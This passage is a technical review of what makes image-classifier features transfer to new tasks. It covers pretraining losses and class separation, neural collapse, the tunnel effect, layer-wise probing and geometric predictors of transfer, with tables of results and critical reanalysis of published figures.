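The other five losses are variations on cross-entropy. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Dropout sets random features to zero before they reach the head during training. The remaining three put a larger penalty on the head's weights, penalise large logits, or divide the logits by the length of the logit vector.

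The table lists the losses in order of class separation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when images of the same class have more similar features. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Pretraining loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, probe | Pets, probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
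| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Dropout before the head | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Larger penalty on head weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

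Seven of the alternatives beat softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet by a small but statistically significant 0.5 to 0.9 points. Squared error did not beat it significantly. On the target tasks, softmax features gave the best probe accuracy on every dataset except Pets, with a tie on the scene dataset SUN397. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points better than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points worse on Stanford Cars.

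The same pattern appeared in Inception v3 networks, which lack ResNet-50's shortcut connections, and in probes for five conditions in chest X-rays, which look very different from natural photographs. For oedema, softmax features had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.764 for cosine softmax and 0.722 for squared error.

Full fine-tuning removed most of the differences. On Cars, all nine losses ended between 91.2% and 91.8%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the losses mainly alter the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway. On SUN397, however, fine-tuned cosine softmax networks reached 56.9%, compared with 63.4% for softmax ones.

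The ranking also changes when the images shift but the classes stay the same. With the original heads, cosine softmax reached 24.8% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, and softmax reached 21.8%. On ImageNet-V2, they reached 65.8% and 65.0%. So cosine softmax is better than softmax for recognising the same classes in new images, but worse for fitting a probe to new classes.

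### Class separation

The measure of class separation compares two average distances between feature vectors:

S = 1 − d_within / d_total.

The distance between two images is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their feature vectors. d_within is the average distance between images of the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs of images, with every class weighted equally. S is 0 if images of the same class are on average no closer together than images overall, and 1 if all feature vectors within each class point in the same direction.

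When every feature vector has length 1, S is also the share of the total variance that lies between the class means, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 1/S − 1. This ratio is 1.87 for softmax, 0.56 for cosine softmax and 0.18 for squared error. In a softmax network, most of the variation in the features is therefore among images with the same label, and a probe for a finer task has to rely on that variation.

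Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93. Nine is a small sample, and the losses differ in other ways. For example, cosine softmax and squared error leave fewer than a quarter of the features non-zero, compared with 92.8% for softmax. Kornblith and colleagues retrained with cosine softmax alone at eight temperatures to vary separation more smoothly.

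The temperature sets how large a difference in angle the network needs. Ignore the biases and suppose the cosine for the correct class exceeds each of the other 999 by g. The correct class then gets the probability

p_y = 1 / (1 + 999·exp(−g/τ)),

which reaches 99% when g = 11.5τ. The table gives this required gap next to the measured results for five of the temperatures.

| Temperature τ | Gap for 99% confidence | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars, probe | Birdsnap, probe |
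|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 57.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 35.5 |

At τ = 0.01, a feature vector can point well away from its class's weight vector and still give a confident prediction. At τ = 0.08, it has to point almost exactly along the weight vector, because the gap between the correct cosine and the others can be at most about 1 for all classes at once. Training therefore removes any part of the feature vector that does not help identify the class, because that part makes the vector longer without raising the correct cosine, which lowers confidence.

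As τ rises from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy does not change but probe accuracy on Cars falls by 19 points, so ImageNet accuracy cannot determine transfer here. At τ = 0.02, cosine softmax has nearly the same separation and the same ImageNet accuracy as ordinary softmax, and its probe accuracy on Cars is within two points. This suggests that separation matters more than the loss formula.

Accuracy can also rise without more class separation. Training softmax networks with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but barely changed class separation, from 0.349 to 0.353. Combining two of the alternative losses gave no meaningful gain in accuracy over using one. These results suggest that the alternative losses work in the same way and that data augmentation works differently.

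### An example with two subclasses

An invented example shows how the same change in the features can help the original head and hurt a probe. Suppose the pretraining labels are "dog" and "cat", and each species has a long-haired and a short-haired kind. The backbone outputs two features, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The first has a mean of +2 for dogs and −2 for cats. The second has a mean of +s for long-haired animals and −s for short-haired ones.

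A probe separating long-haired from short-haired dogs can use only the second feature. Its best threshold is 0, so its accuracy is Φ(s).

The original head needs only the first feature, but a head trained on limited data may also put some weight on the second. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, a long-haired dog has an average score of 2 + 0.5s, a short-haired dog has an average score of 2 − 0.5s, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √1.25. The head's accuracy is the average of Φ((2 + 0.5s)/√1.25) and Φ((2 − 0.5s)/√1.25).

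Class separation, computed here directly from variances, is the variance between the species means divided by the total variance, or 4/(6 + s²). The variance between the means is 4, and the total is that 4 plus 1 for the noise in the first feature and s² + 1 for the second feature.

| Subclass signal s | Class separation | Dog or cat, original head | Long- or short-haired, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
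| 2 | 0.40 | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 94.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 96.0% | 69.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 96.2% | 59.9% |

When training shrinks s, short-haired dogs and long-haired cats are no longer hard for the head to classify, so accuracy on the pretraining task rises by nearly six points. However, the probe's accuracy falls by almost 38 points.

This happens only if the noise in the second feature stays the same size. If training shrank the signal and its noise by the same factor, a probe without a penalty could undo the change by using a larger weight, as the previous section explained. In a real network, transfer may get worse partly because some information has disappeared and partly because other information is still there but too faint for a penalised probe to use.

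### When the new task shares classes with the old one

Class separation helps if the new task uses the same classes the network was trained on. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the ImageNet heads with new ones for the same 1,000 classes, fitted on only 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. On 10,000 other validation images, softmax features now did worst, and features with more class separation did substantially better. The researchers describe such features as "overfit" to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

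The Pets dataset is a natural example of this. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and it is the one dataset where softmax did not give the best probe. Label smoothing, which has somewhat higher separation than softmax, reached 92.9%, compared with 92.0% for softmax. Very high separation still hurt, and squared error reached only 84.7%.

Shared class names are an imperfect measure of overlap. In CIFAR-100, 61 of the 100 classes correspond to ImageNet classes or groups of ImageNet classes, but the images are so small that an ImageNet classifier recognises few of them. So the researchers also measured overlap by running the softmax ImageNet classifier on each target dataset, matching every ImageNet class to the target class that gave the best overall accuracy, and counting how often the matched class was correct.

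| Target dataset | Accuracy of matched ImageNet answers | Classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 71.2% | 25 of 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1% | 9 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.6% | 61 of 100 |
| SUN397 | 20.2% | 39 of 397 |
| Food-101 | 15.4% | 7 of 101 |
| Flowers | 7.6% | 1 of 102 |
| Stanford Cars | 4.0% | 0 of 196 |

This check takes little work and gives a developer a rough idea of which kind of features a target task will reward. The kind of features a task rewards may also explain some conflicting results from much larger pretraining datasets. Kornblith and colleagues mention two studies in which a stronger penalty on the head's weights improved few-shot probes on some target tasks. They suspect that those tasks shared classes with the pretraining data, but did not test this. They also warn that they used networks and datasets of moderate size, and that a dataset with many more classes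 might weaken the trade-off.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of class separation. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in classifiers trained beyond the point where they make no errors on the training data. As training continues, four things tend to happen:

1. The feature vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. The cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
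3. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The head in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) uses one measure for each property. Σ_W is the average within-class covariance of the features, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. The columns of Z are the class means minus the overall mean μ. The matrix E = (I − 11ᵀ/K)/√(K − 1), where 1 is a vector of ones, is the pattern of a perfect simplex.

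| Measure | Formula | What a value of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K | no variation within classes |
| NC2 | ‖WWᵀ/‖WWᵀ‖ − E‖ | the head's weight vectors form a simplex |
| NC3 | ‖WZ/‖WZ‖ − E‖ | the weight vectors line up with the class means |
| NC4 | ‖b + Wμ‖ | the bias only corrects for the overall mean |

Low values mean strong collapse, and NC1 is the metric most closely related to class separation. Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks were far from full collapse, because ImageNet accuracy peaked before training error reached zero. The softmax networks classified 93.6% of their training images correctly. Still, NC1 was 21.2 for softmax, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the logit penalty, so the losses with more class separation were also nearer to collapse.

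### Separate layers for transfer and detection

Collapse is useful for a different task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a classifier should flag an image that belongs to none of its classes instead of assigning it to one. If each known class occupies a tight cluster, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside all of them.

Harun and colleagues found that detecting unfamiliar images conflicts with transferring to new datasets. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. For detection, they computed a score from the logits, set a threshold that 95% of the familiar images pass, and counted the unfamiliar images that also pass. For transfer, they trained probes on each new dataset. Across the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network, lower NC1 (stronger collapse) went with fewer detection errors (correlation 0.77) and more transfer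 errors (−0.60). Layers also differ in other ways, so these correlations alone do not show that collapse is the cause.

Their remedy is to assign the two goals to different layers. The encoder, which is the ordinary backbone, supplies features for probes. They add a term to its loss that pushes each image's feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch:

L_reg = −(1/N) Σₙ log minᵢ≠ₙ ‖z̄ₙ − z̄ᵢ‖,

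where z̄ₙ is the feature vector of image n scaled to length 1 and N is the batch size. If all images of a class moved to one point, the distances would go to 0 and this term to infinity, so the encoder cannot collapse completely. They also replace batch normalisation, which scales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone.

A two-layer projector between the encoder and the head encourages collapse, and its weights stay fixed in the shape of a simplex throughout training. The full network, including the projector, performs classification and detection.

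The table compares the plain networks with the two parts of the new design. Errors are percentages averaged over the eight datasets.

| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | plain network | 0.766 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | plain network | 1.110 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
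| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | plain network | 2.467 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

In all three networks, the encoder transfers better and the projector detects unfamiliar images better. Accuracy on the original 100 classes drops by less than one point. Detection is still poor, since 65% of unfamiliar images pass as familiar even in the best case.

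The improvement in transfer over the plain network is less consistent, at 7.7 points for VGG17, 1.7 for ResNet18 and 0.05 for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, even though the ViT-Tiny encoder is much less collapsed than the plain network. For VGG17, most of the gain comes from the choice of normalisation. With batch normalisation instead of group normalisation, the same design had a transfer error of 51.96%, worse than the plain network, while removing the nearest-neighbour term raised the error by only 2.7 points. Group normalisation reduces collapse in the encoder (NC1 rises from 1.40 to 2.18), but it may also help transfer in other ways.

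NC1 also doesn't explain why transfer differs between losses. The VGG17 encoder was about equally collapsed on the pretraining classes when trained with squared error (NC1 of 2.27) and with cross-entropy (2.18), but its transfer error was 59.56% with squared error and 41.85% with cross-entropy. Transfer depends on which variation within the classes survives, and NC1 measures only the total amount.

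### When collapse carries over to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. They argue that collapse on the pretraining classes can extend to new classes, and that this explains why pretrained networks can learn a new task from a few examples.

Their measure of collapse applies to any two classes. For classes P and Q with feature means μ_P and μ_Q, it is

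V(P, Q) = (Var(P) + Var(Q)) / (2‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²),

where Var is the average squared distance of a feature vector from its class mean. A small V means two tight, distant clusters. If V is small for the new classes, then even a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class mean, estimated from a few examples, will be accurate.

They prove that the average V over new classes is at most the average V over the pretraining classes plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of pretraining classes. The proof makes several assumptions:

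- The pretraining classes and the new classes are random draws from the same pool of classes.
- There are many pretraining classes, and many images of each, so that collapse on the training images extends to other images of the same classes.
- The backbone keeps the means of all classes in the pool apart, including those it has not seen. The extra terms contain the smallest distance between any two class means in the denominator, squared or to a higher power.

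The dog and cat example violates the last assumption. As s falls from 2 to 0.25, V between dogs and cats falls from 0.375 to 0.129, so the pretraining classes become more collapsed. V between long-haired and short-haired dogs rises from 0.125 to 8, because their means move closer together while the noise stays the same. The bound still holds, but it gives almost no information when two class means nearly coincide.

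Stanford Cars also does not fit the first assumption well, because its 196 classes are all car models rather than a random sample of the kinds of object in ImageNet. The experiments use datasets made by randomly splitting one set of classes into old and new, which satisfies the assumption almost by construction.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes from standard few-shot benchmarks, then fitted heads to random five-class tasks made from other classes, with five labelled images per class. With more pretraining classes, V on the new classes fell and accuracy on the new tasks rose. V on the pretraining classes also rose, because a task with more classes is harder to fit. So the networks that transferred best were less collapsed on their own training classes, which agrees with Kornblith and colleagues. On one benchmark made from ImageNet classes, a network reached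 72.0% accuracy on the new tasks, compared with 20% for guessing.

Training for longer on the original classes could also hurt transfer. Networks from the first 60 epochs typically did a few points better than those from the end of training, and the researchers attribute the difference to overfitting to the source data and classes.

The theory gives only a loose bound on the error. For five classes with five examples each, the general bound is 76.8·V, which is below 100% only if V is under 0.013. V was mostly much larger on the new classes than on the pretraining classes, yet the heads were reasonably accurate.

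In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured collapse on both the pretraining and the downstream data. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training, then fitted probes on CIFAR-10. Less collapse on the pretraining data, which means a higher NC1, went with more accurate probes, but only up to a point. The benefit stopped at an NC1 of about 1.0 in one set of networks and continued beyond 2.0 in another. A network with random weights has very high NC1 and poor features, so weak collapse alone does not guarantee good transfer.

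On the target data the relationship was reversed, with more collapse going with better probes. Networks with a lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of aircraft, textures and pets. Li and colleagues found the same tendency among publicly available networks pretrained on ImageNet. This fits the subclass example, in which good features form tight clusters, far apart, for the new classes, regardless of how they are arranged for the old ones.

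Computing NC1 on the target data requires target labels, so it cannot replace a labelled sample. After fine-tuning, a low NC1 on the training images can also be a poor guide to test accuracy. On Pets, fully fine-tuning a ResNet-50 lowered NC1 on the training images from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 90.9% for a probe on the frozen features. The fine-tuned network clustered the few thousand training images more tightly than new ones.

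## What inside a network shows that its features will not transfer?

The probes described so far mostly used the last features before the head. Researchers can also fit a probe to each earlier layer to find where a network loses information that a new task needs, but this requires labelled images from the new task. Other researchers look for signs of poor transfer in the features of the original training classes, so that a developer could compare backbones before having any target data.

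### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets on small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, and fitted a linear probe to every layer. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on the seventh layer reached 98% of the network's final accuracy, so the later layers added almost no accuracy. They call the early layers that make the classes linearly separable the extractor, and the remaining layers the tunnel.

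The tunnel still changes the features. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, the number of singular values of a layer's feature covariance matrix that exceed one thousandth of the largest. Each singular value is the variance along one direction, so the count leaves out directions whose standard deviation is below about 3% of the maximum. In the tunnel, the rank fell to roughly the number of training classes. The features also moved towards neural collapse, starting many layers before the head.

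They then trained probes on the layers of the CIFAR-10 networks to classify ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy on these classes fell in the tunnel along with the rank, and in most experiments it was highest at the last layer before the tunnel.

Low rank limits what a linear probe can fit. If the features span r dimensions, a linear classifier with a bias can fit every two-way labelling of at most r + 1 images, which is 11 images for a rank of 10 and 501 for a rank of 500. The directions that the numerical rank leaves out may still contain useful information, but a penalised probe can hardly use them because the features have such small values along them.

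In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra depth only made it longer. Training on fewer classes also lengthened it. Adding images without adding classes made little difference for VGG-19, whose tunnel began at the seventh layer for both CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10. The tunnel formed very early, as the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps.

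### When a tunnel forms

All these networks were trained on 32 × 32 pixel images from at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect extends to other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes to their layers. For each network, they used the training task and eight other datasets.

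They measured the strength of a tunnel by the share of OOD accuracy that a network retains:

retained share = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last features) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

If the best layer reaches 75% accuracy and the last features reach 60%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy. When retention was averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Only four retained 95% or more.

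The table shows the average retained share in matched comparisons.

| Comparison | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Without or with random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| VGG with 11 or 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| VGG with or without pooling in the first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| 3 × 3 first filter (VGG-17) or 7 × 7 (ResNet-18) | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Fewer parameters per image (VGG-11) or more (ResNet-34) | 87.2% | 62.8% |

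The last two rows compare different architectures, so filter size or parameter count may not be the only cause of the difference.

In a joint analysis of all the variables, the number of training classes had the largest effect on the retained share. Dividing a fixed set of 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had a much smaller effect.

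Image resolution had a small effect on the retained share but a large effect on a second measure, the product of the above-chance accuracies on the training task and the new task. The second measure is needed because a network with poor features in every layer can still have a retained share of 100%.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used backbones pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had weak ones. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, until it takes up the whole network. So strong tunnels are more likely in a network trained from scratch on a few classes than in a standard ImageNet backbone.

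The two studies differ on what the late layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on one half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half. When they combined the first extractor with the tunnel saved after the second half, accuracy on the first half was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-18 and two halves of their 100 ImageNet classes, using 224-pixel images. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 54.3%, so the late layers of that network had learned something specific to their classes.

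### Which layer and which module to probe

If the late layers discard useful information, a developer can fit the new classifier to an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025) tried this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, using frozen, publicly available networks on nine datasets with label-preserving shifts. They fitted the classifiers on labelled OOD data in one setting and on ID data only in the other.

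When classifiers were fitted on plenty of labelled OOD data, using the best intermediate layer of a ResNet instead of the last features raised accuracy by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. For vision transformers, the differences were only 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. When the researchers fitted the classifiers on ID data only, using an earlier layer still raised accuracy on CelebA by about 20 points. They call this setting zero-shot, but they chose the layer using labelled OOD validation images, so a developer without such labels could not follow the procedure.

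Researchers can also choose where to probe within each layer of a transformer. Each layer, or block, contains an attention module, which combines information from different parts of the image, followed by a feedforward network, which processes each part separately. The feedforward network expands the feature vector (typically to four times its length), applies a non-linear activation and compresses it again. A normalisation step precedes each module, and the block adds each module's output to its input. Researchers usually probe the output of the whole block.

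*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compares eight positions within every block of one vision transformer, which has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent at three of these positions, each at its best layer.

| Dataset | Block output | Normalised input to the feedforward network | Activation inside the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
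| Flowers | 96.62 | 96.62 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 92.20 | 85.30 |
| Pets | 89.18 | 89.51 | 83.46 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75 | 67.75 | 71.15 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.80 | 59.95 | 63.35 |
| Sketches | 32.99 | 33.07 | 34.90 |

The activation was the best of these positions on the datasets that the study treats as strongly shifted and the worst on the others. On the shifted datasets, the study's layer-by-layer plots show that the activation did best in intermediate layers and that its accuracy fell sharply in the last ones. The normalised input is a safer choice when the size of the shift is unknown, though it hardly differs from the block output.

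The same study concludes that distribution shift is the main reason final layers do worse. Its evidence is that the last layers gave the best probes after the researchers fine-tuned the network on the target dataset. But fine-tuning trains those layers to predict the same labels as the probe, so we would expect them to improve regardless of why they did worse before. The study also did not measure shift directly, and ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning.

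In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The activation was the best module in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Always probing it in the final layer beat the usual block output in 63.7% of combinations and recovered on average 41.9% of the gain available from the best position. The average improvement on the 307-million-parameter models ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 for a supervised vision transformer.

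The advice to use the final layer contradicts the smaller study's finding that the final-layer activation did badly under strong shift. One difference is that the smaller study probed a single summary token, while Odonnat and colleagues averaged the features of all image patches. They didn't test whether this explains the disagreement.

Odonnat and colleagues also found that the gain from the best position was larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But they defined difficulty as the average error of the ordinary probe, and a probe with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point. The share of errors removed can be larger on an easier dataset. For the supervised transformer, the best position removed about half of the errors on Flowers (accuracy rose from 89.9% to 95.3%) but less than a tenth on Infograph, a set of drawings and diagrams (23.9% to 31.1%). They describe their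 findings on when the gains are larger as "observational, not causal".

### Effective dimension and utility

Probing every layer requires a target task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked instead for measures that predict transfer using only the training distribution. Their two main measures, effective dimension and utility, describe the cloud of feature vectors that each class's images form.

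The measures come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier separates such clouds. Suppose we project the features onto a random subspace. If the classes are easy to separate, they remain separable even when the subspace has few dimensions. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain linearly separable with probability at least one half. For P classes,

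N_crit = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)].

D, the effective dimension, measures how many of the directions in which images of a class vary matter for separating the classes. For a class whose features form a sphere in a random position, D is the dimension of the sphere. R, the effective radius, is the size of this variation compared with the distance of the class centre from the origin. Ψ, the effective utility, is a number between 0 and 1 that is low when a network has reduced the variation within its classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate. Ψ approaches 0 as each class shrinks to a single point.

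For each random direction, the theory picks out one point in each cloud, called an anchor point, that matters most for separating the classes. The measures are averages over these anchor points, so some images count more than others, just as the boundary of a support vector machine depends only on the images nearest to it.

A low D makes the training classes easier to separate. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.92, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N_crit from 10.9 to 8.7. But Chou and colleagues found that a low D is associated with poor transfer, which is consistent with the earlier findings on class separation.

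The researchers trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly, and in-distribution test accuracy stayed between 88% and 95%. They then froze the backbones and fitted probes on CIFAR-100.

Networks with nearly identical ID accuracy could have very different probe accuracy. Higher D and higher Ψ correlated with higher probe accuracy in every architecture, while ID accuracy correlated weakly and inconsistently with transfer. Computing the measures on training images, or replacing CIFAR-100 with shrunken ImageNet images, gave the same patterns. The comparison covered only networks of similar accuracy, which suits a developer choosing among good models but also weakens any correlation with ID accuracy. Over a wider range,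 ID accuracy might predict transfer well.

A simpler measure, the participation ratio, was also a good predictor. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of a class's features along its principal directions, this ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 10 when the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. NC1, the measure of neural collapse, and the numerical rank were weaker or less consistent predictors, though the rank failed in only a few cases, such as VGG-19 with one of the optimisers.

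The result does not extend to label-preserving shifts. When Chou and colleagues tested the original classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ID test accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every corruption. So the same networks can show accuracy on the line under one shift even though their ID accuracy is a poor predictor of transfer to new classes.

### Twenty pairs of ImageNet weights

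Chou and colleagues then took 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with two published sets of ImageNet weights. The second set, v2, always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They computed D and Ψ on ImageNet images and predicted that the weights with the higher values would give better probes on nine other datasets. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or if either difference was smaller than the sum of the standard errors.

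They report correct predictions in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%), compared with 37.22% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. The paper's text describes 15 architectures with a prediction, but the detailed results list 14, which at nine comparisons each gives 126. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, which would cover all 20 architectures. The table below scores both rules on the same 126 comparisons, using the published probe accuracies.

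| Architectures | Comparisons | D and Ψ right | ImageNet accuracy right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet-V3 and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 126 | 92 | 40 |

On the same comparisons as the geometric measures, ImageNet accuracy was right only 32% of the time, so using different denominators had understated the geometric measures' advantage. If the figure of 67 is correct, ImageNet accuracy was right in 27 of the other 54 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

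ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline for the geometric measures, though, because choosing by it always gives v2, and always picking v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The measures picked v1 for every architecture in the table except WideResNet-50, so they did better than always picking v1 only by correctly choosing v2 there. The nine comparisons for each architecture also share a single prediction, and more than half of the architectures are RegNets, so the evidence amounts to far fewer than 126 independent tests.

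Differences in training might explain much of the pattern. Chou and colleagues note that the v2 recipes often added augmentation or regularisation such as label smoothing, which lowered probe accuracy in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. A developer who knew the recipes might have made many of the same predictions without computing anything.

The measures did worst on the two largest vision transformers, with five correct predictions out of 18. For ViT-L/16, D fell from 9.56 in v1 to 6.49 in v2, the largest drop of any pair, yet v2 was better on five of the nine datasets. For ViT-H/14, v2 raised probe accuracy on iNaturalist, a large set of plant and animal species, from 59.6% to 69.8%. Chou and colleagues' labels v1 and v2 also have a different meaning for the transformers. In v1, a pretrained backbone stays frozen and only a linear head is fitted to ImageNet, while in v2 the whole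 network is fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning therefore evidently improved some features for other tasks while reducing D.

Other measures, including NC1, the numerical rank and the participation ratio, used alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of their predictions, so D and Ψ have no clear advantage over simpler alternatives. With full fine-tuning on the target task, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

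### Predicting accuracy when the labels stay the same

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, address a different problem, which is to rank finished classifiers by their accuracy after a label-preserving shift without using any target data. Agreement-on-the-line needs unlabelled target images, but STAMP uses only pairs of images from the source distribution. Some pairs belong together, such as two chest X-rays of the same patient or two ImageNet photographs of the same class. Others are random pairs of different patients or classes. The score is

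STAMP = 1 − (mean squared distance between outputs for matched pairs) / (the same for random pairs),

where the output is the classifier's vector of predicted probabilities. If the mean squared distances are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.75.

On average, the squared difference within a matched pair is twice the within-group variance, and within a random pair it is about twice the total variance. The score therefore estimates the share of the output variance that lies between groups. This is nearly the same calculation as class separation, applied to the outputs instead of the features. High class separation was associated with poor transfer to new classes, but STAMP concerns accuracy on the original classes.

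Mahbub and Biswas used STAMP to score 44 chest X-ray models on data from the National Institutes of Health, then compared the ranking with the models' performance on four other collections. The rank correlation was between 0.844 and 0.855 on three of them. On the fourth, which tests only for pneumonia, it was 0.311, and rose to 0.663 when they computed STAMP for pneumonia alone. Among 27 ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.984 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and at least 0.905 on four other shifted datasets.

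In-distribution performance predicted the X-ray results about as well as STAMP did. On the three collections where STAMP did well, its correlation with shifted performance on the probit scale was 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for in-distribution performance, and the differences were not significant. STAMP added some information, since it had a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.51 with the models' deviations from the accuracy line. On the ImageNet models, it still predicted shifted accuracy after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, with partial correlations of at least 0.66.

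The X-ray models also fall into two groups. Those fine-tuned with labels scored between 0.754 and 0.805, and probes on frozen features from other kinds of pretraining scored between 0.626 and 0.753. Part of the correlation across all 44 models could therefore reflect the difference between these groups, and a developer would know which group a model belongs to without computing a score.

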